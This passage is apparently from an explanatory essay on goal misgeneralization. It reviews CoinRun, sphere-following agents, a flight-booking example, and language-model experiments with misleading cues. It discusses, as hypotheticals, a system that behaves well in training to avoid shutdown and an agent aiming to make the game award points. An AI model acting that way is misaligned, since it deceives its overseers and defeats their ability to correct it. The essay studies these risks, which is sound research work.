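The designer might not need to know which feature matters. Suppose a game has 50 features that are normally fixed, and the generator changes each independently in 2 percent of levels. The average level then has one changed feature, and about 36 percent of levels have none, so most of the training still resembles the original game. But in two of the three grid games, ordinary training needed changes in about 10 percent of levels. At that rate, the average level would have five changed features and only about 1 level in 200 would have none, so the agent would be learning a different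 and probably much harder game.

This calculation assumes that the shares measured for one feature in one game carry over to many features at once, which nobody has tested. CoinRun was also probably an easy case, since an agent that runs right passes most of the coins anyway. A designer with a new task would not know in advance whether 2 percent would be enough, because the share an agent needs can depend on details as small as the input format.

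The experiments show that a small share of training can be enough to correct a goal in at least one game. It is an extrapolation to say that wrong goals generally take little training to correct.

### Someone has to think of the right variation

The moved-coin experiments worked because researchers already suspected that the agents were running to the right. According to Shah and colleagues, a core difficulty of diverse training is that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before using the system. They point out that people often fail to do this even in image classification, which is simpler. In one case they cite, a program for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Another program predicted pneumonia more often in X-rays from hospitals whose patients were sicker. Thousands more images from the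 same sources would probably have contained the same clues.

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that nobody had designed to show one. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in the right order, which changed each episode. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent learned to remember the order and continue alone.

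In training, the agent's partner was sometimes absent, which taught the agent to use its memory, but the partner never went to the spheres in the wrong order. When Shah and colleagues gave the agent a partner that always went in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the penalties, and scored far below a policy that acts at random. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

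This case also supports the worry that the wrong kind of diversity makes matters worse by building skills that serve the wrong goal. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of about 0 or 1, whereas the skilful agent kept collecting penalties. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* repeats a warning from other researchers that making a system's skills more robust without correcting its goal could worsen outcomes.

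CoinRun is weak evidence that a skilled agent with the wrong goal does more harm than an unskilled one. Missing the coin and dying both earn 0 points, and an agent that is good at running right picks up coins by accident that a less skilled agent would never reach. The skilled agent does more harm only where it can do harm, as it could in the sphere game.

Methods that search for high-regret levels solve only part of the problem, because designers must still foresee what might change. In a game, designers can list the objects and move them around. Shah and colleagues give examples of things that stay fixed throughout training in the real world, such as the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. Once the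 pandemic begins, it keeps booking tables although she now prefers video calls. Her earlier requests could have been highly varied and still not have included any made during a pandemic.

### How often does this happen?

A sceptic could object that these experiments used small networks in simple games, and that researchers went looking for failures. Shah and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples give little information about how likely it is in practice.

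Researchers could measure how often features that stay fixed in training lead to wrong goals by changing each one in a test and counting how often the agent then pursues a wrong goal. In CoinRun, they could change the coin's colour, the side on which the character starts or the height of its jumps. Some changes would make no difference, some would ruin the agent's play, and some would reveal a wrong goal. The moved-coin experiments can't provide a rate because they changed only one such feature, which researchers chose expecting trouble.

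The sceptic's description of the games is partly wrong, though. Langosco and colleagues altered the training levels of their maze and key games to create misleading correlations, but they left CoinRun's training levels unchanged. OpenAI had built CoinRun to measure generalization, and the misleading correlation was already there before anyone looked for it, as it was in the sphere game.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin experiment to explain how AI systems can acquire the wrong goals. According to its summary, the agent ignored the moved coin and went to the coin's original location. This is mostly accurate, but the agent continued past that location when the end wall let it through. The experiment is a good example of what can happen, because a single clear case is enough to refute the idea that varied training always produces the intended goal. It doesn't show how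 common such failures are in large AI systems.

### Goals that pay in every level

If a designer moves the coin in every level, an agent can no longer earn full reward by going right, but it can by touching round yellow things, as long as the coin is the only round yellow thing in the game. To rule out that goal, the designer would have to add yellow balls that earn nothing, and even then an agent that learned to touch flat yellow things might still earn full reward.

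This problem occurred with the agents trained to reach a yellow line. The line's position was random, so the agents could not learn location as a proxy goal, but they still differed in whether they preferred a yellow gem or a green line.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point formally. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are best for both goals in every situation that occurs in training. Training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in other situations. Like the first theorem about rare distinguishing levels, this result shows only that such an outcome is possible.

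Shah and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with an assistant that learns to book flights by watching a customer, Alice. It gives each flight a score:

score = *a* × price + *b* × stops + *c* × night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. The assistant looks for weights that explain Alice's choices. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. In both of her past bookings, only one of the available flights was non-stop, and she took it. These choices also fit the weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who likes expensive night flights. An assistant that learns those weights books the worst flight available when a new set of options comes up.

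More bookings of the same kind would help little, because the number of stops could explain all of them. Suppose instead that Alice chooses the cheaper of two non-stop flights that are otherwise identical. That rules out a preference for high prices, but the weights −1, −5 and 2 still fit all her choices, so the assistant may still infer that she likes night flights. Correcting this takes another well-chosen example, because an example can only eliminate wrong goals that would have led to a different choice.

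Varying the training levels, however widely, would not rule out every unintended goal. One example is the goal of making the game award 10 points. CoinRun awards these points when the character reaches the coin, so this goal and the intended one favour the same actions in every level the designer could add. A level that separated them would have to award points for something other than reaching the coin, and its reward would then be wrong. The two goals favour different actions only if the agent finds another way to raise its score.

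Shah and colleagues describe a more worrying hypothetical case of a system that has a goal its designers don't want and predicts that they will shut it down if it misbehaves, so during training it acts exactly like a system with the intended goal. If it can always tell when it is in training, more varied training tasks won't expose it.

The last two cases are arguments about what a training reward cannot rule out, not evidence that any agent has learned such a goal. A CoinRun network takes small images as input and outputs button presses, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it represents its own score or its designers. The arguments matter more for systems that have a lot of information about how people train and test them.

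Varying the objects that earn reward can also broaden an agent's goal. Brown and Young found that maze agents trained to reach objects in a wider range of colours and shapes pursued more kinds of object in later tests. Drawing CoinRun's coin in many colours might therefore teach an agent to ignore colour, or it might teach it to run into anything that isn't moving. To get the intended goal, the designer would probably need to include objects that earn no reward as well as varied coins.

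### More tasks make language models more skilful

Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning, after first training them to predict large amounts of text. This has revived the question of how many training tasks a system needs. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 training environments in *RLVE*. Each is a program that generates one type of problem, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku puzzles, and checks the answers. The problems get harder as the model improves.

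Researchers trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, then tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. All four models did better on these unfamiliar types of problem when they had trained on more environments. The gain came from having more types of problem rather than more problems, since a single environment can generate problems without limit. Adding environments is therefore closer to adding new games than to adding CoinRun levels.

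In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues took a small model that had almost stopped improving and trained it further on all 400 environments. Its average score on six reasoning tests rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the score by only 0.49 points, even though it used more than three times as much computation.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar benefit. A model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The two sets also differed in ways other than the number of environments, so this is weaker evidence that variety itself helps.

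These results are about skill. In Zeng and colleagues' environments, a model gets its reward when the checking program accepts its answer. A model that aimed to solve the problem and one that aimed to satisfy the checker would score equally well wherever the checker was correct, whether there were 4 environments or 400. The experiments were not meant to distinguish between these two kinds of model.

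### Misleading cues in language models

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment more like the coin experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, where code is more useful. Every factual question carried a tag that looked like a label from a web index. The tag had no bearing on whether a search was needed, but in training it appeared only where searching helped.

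The researchers then put the tag on mathematics problems. On a set of school-level problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1 percent of cases with the tag and 0.9 percent without it. Its accuracy was about the same, at 83.0 percent with the tag and 84.4 percent without it, so someone checking only the answers would hardly have noticed the habit.

The researchers attached tags that suggested programming to the mathematics problems in training, but these had no comparable effect on the agent's use of Python. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent never got better at those problems. Its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45 and 50 percent during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent. This fits Langosco and colleagues' first condition for goal misgeneralization, that the agent must be competent, though a comparison of two tools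 can't establish a general rule.

Varying the training environments may not change a behavior that barely reduces the agent's reward. If the designers had only added the tag to some mathematics problems in training, searching there would have lost the agent hardly any reward, so it might have kept the habit. Yang and colleagues instead changed the reward. They used a second language model to judge every use of a tool, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. Needless searches practically disappeared, but it is less clear why. Only factual questions carried the tag in training, so the penalty must have affected the agent's response to the tag through factual questions judged to need no search, or by making the agent more reluctant to search in general.

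That experiment kept the correlation between tag and task fixed. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, varied a correlation in a way that resembles moving the coin in some levels. They trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights on multiple-choice questions, in which the note "Reward: 5" stood next to the right answer and "Reward: 0" next to the others. The models were always trained to give the right answer, so solving the question and following the note worked equally well in training, much like seeking the coin and running right.

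When the researchers moved the note to a wrong answer, models trained with notes chose that answer in 97 to 100 percent of questions. Models trained without notes did so in 12 to 16 percent. When the notes were removed, the models trained with them still got 72 to 78 percent right on average, so they had kept the ability to answer the questions but didn't use it when a note was present.

For another set of questions, Jia and Wu compared training on notes that were always right with training on notes that were right half the time. They trained three copies of one model for each condition.

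| Notes that marked the right answer in training | Correct without notes | Followed a note on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.0% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 86.0% | 94.6% |

Breaking the correlation in half of the examples nearly eliminated the habit, but this doesn't show whether breaking it in 2 percent would have been enough. In a finer comparison on mathematics questions, models followed the notes more as the notes became more reliable. When the notes were right 95 percent of the time, one model followed them less than two others did, so the share that matters seems to differ between models, as it did between games.

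Jia and Wu mainly used supervised training, in which the model learns from given answers instead of trial and error. They also caution that relying on a cue does not by itself show that a model has an internal goal. Choosing one answer is much simpler than finding a way through a level.

*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models that rate image quality. It compares models trained with a cue that predicted the human ratings to models trained with one unrelated to them. When the researchers reversed the cue's meaning in the test, every model trained with the predictive cue did worse than its counterpart. Because the experiment compares only two settings, it doesn't measure how few exceptions to the predictive cue would have prevented the problem.

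### Where the comparison with CoinRun breaks down

A CoinRun network starts with random weights, so any preference it has for the right-hand side comes from its design and its training in the game, whereas a language model already has associations from the text it was trained on. In *Of Chains and Gains*, the models responded to some of the cues before reinforcement learning began. One of Jia and Wu's comparison models was trained only on general instructions, with no notes, but still followed a misleading note in 59.7 percent of its answers. The meaning of the tags also mattered in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where tags that suggested programming, placed on factual questions, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. Prior knowledge could also help, since a model trained on text about coins might already treat them as worth collecting.

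People can also tell a language model which of the goals left open by training they want it to pursue, but this doesn't always work. When Jia and Wu told two of their trained models to ignore the notes, one still followed misleading notes on 97 percent of questions and the other on 100 percent. The researchers tried only one wording. Shah and colleagues saw a milder failure in Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, which they gave ten worked examples instead of further training. Each example was a sum with two unknown numbers that the model had to ask for. Given 6 + 2, which had no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was before it answered, although its instructions said to give the result once all the values were known. All ten examples had included a question to the user, so always asking at least one question was consistent with them.

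The reward is also less certain for language models. CoinRun's reward is correct in every level, but a language model's answers are often judged by people or other programs, whose judgements can be mistaken or inconsistent. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It nevertheless gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, so it learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for these answers were inconsistent. If the raters did favour harmful advice, adding more harmful requests to the training would have strengthened the behaviour instead of correcting it.
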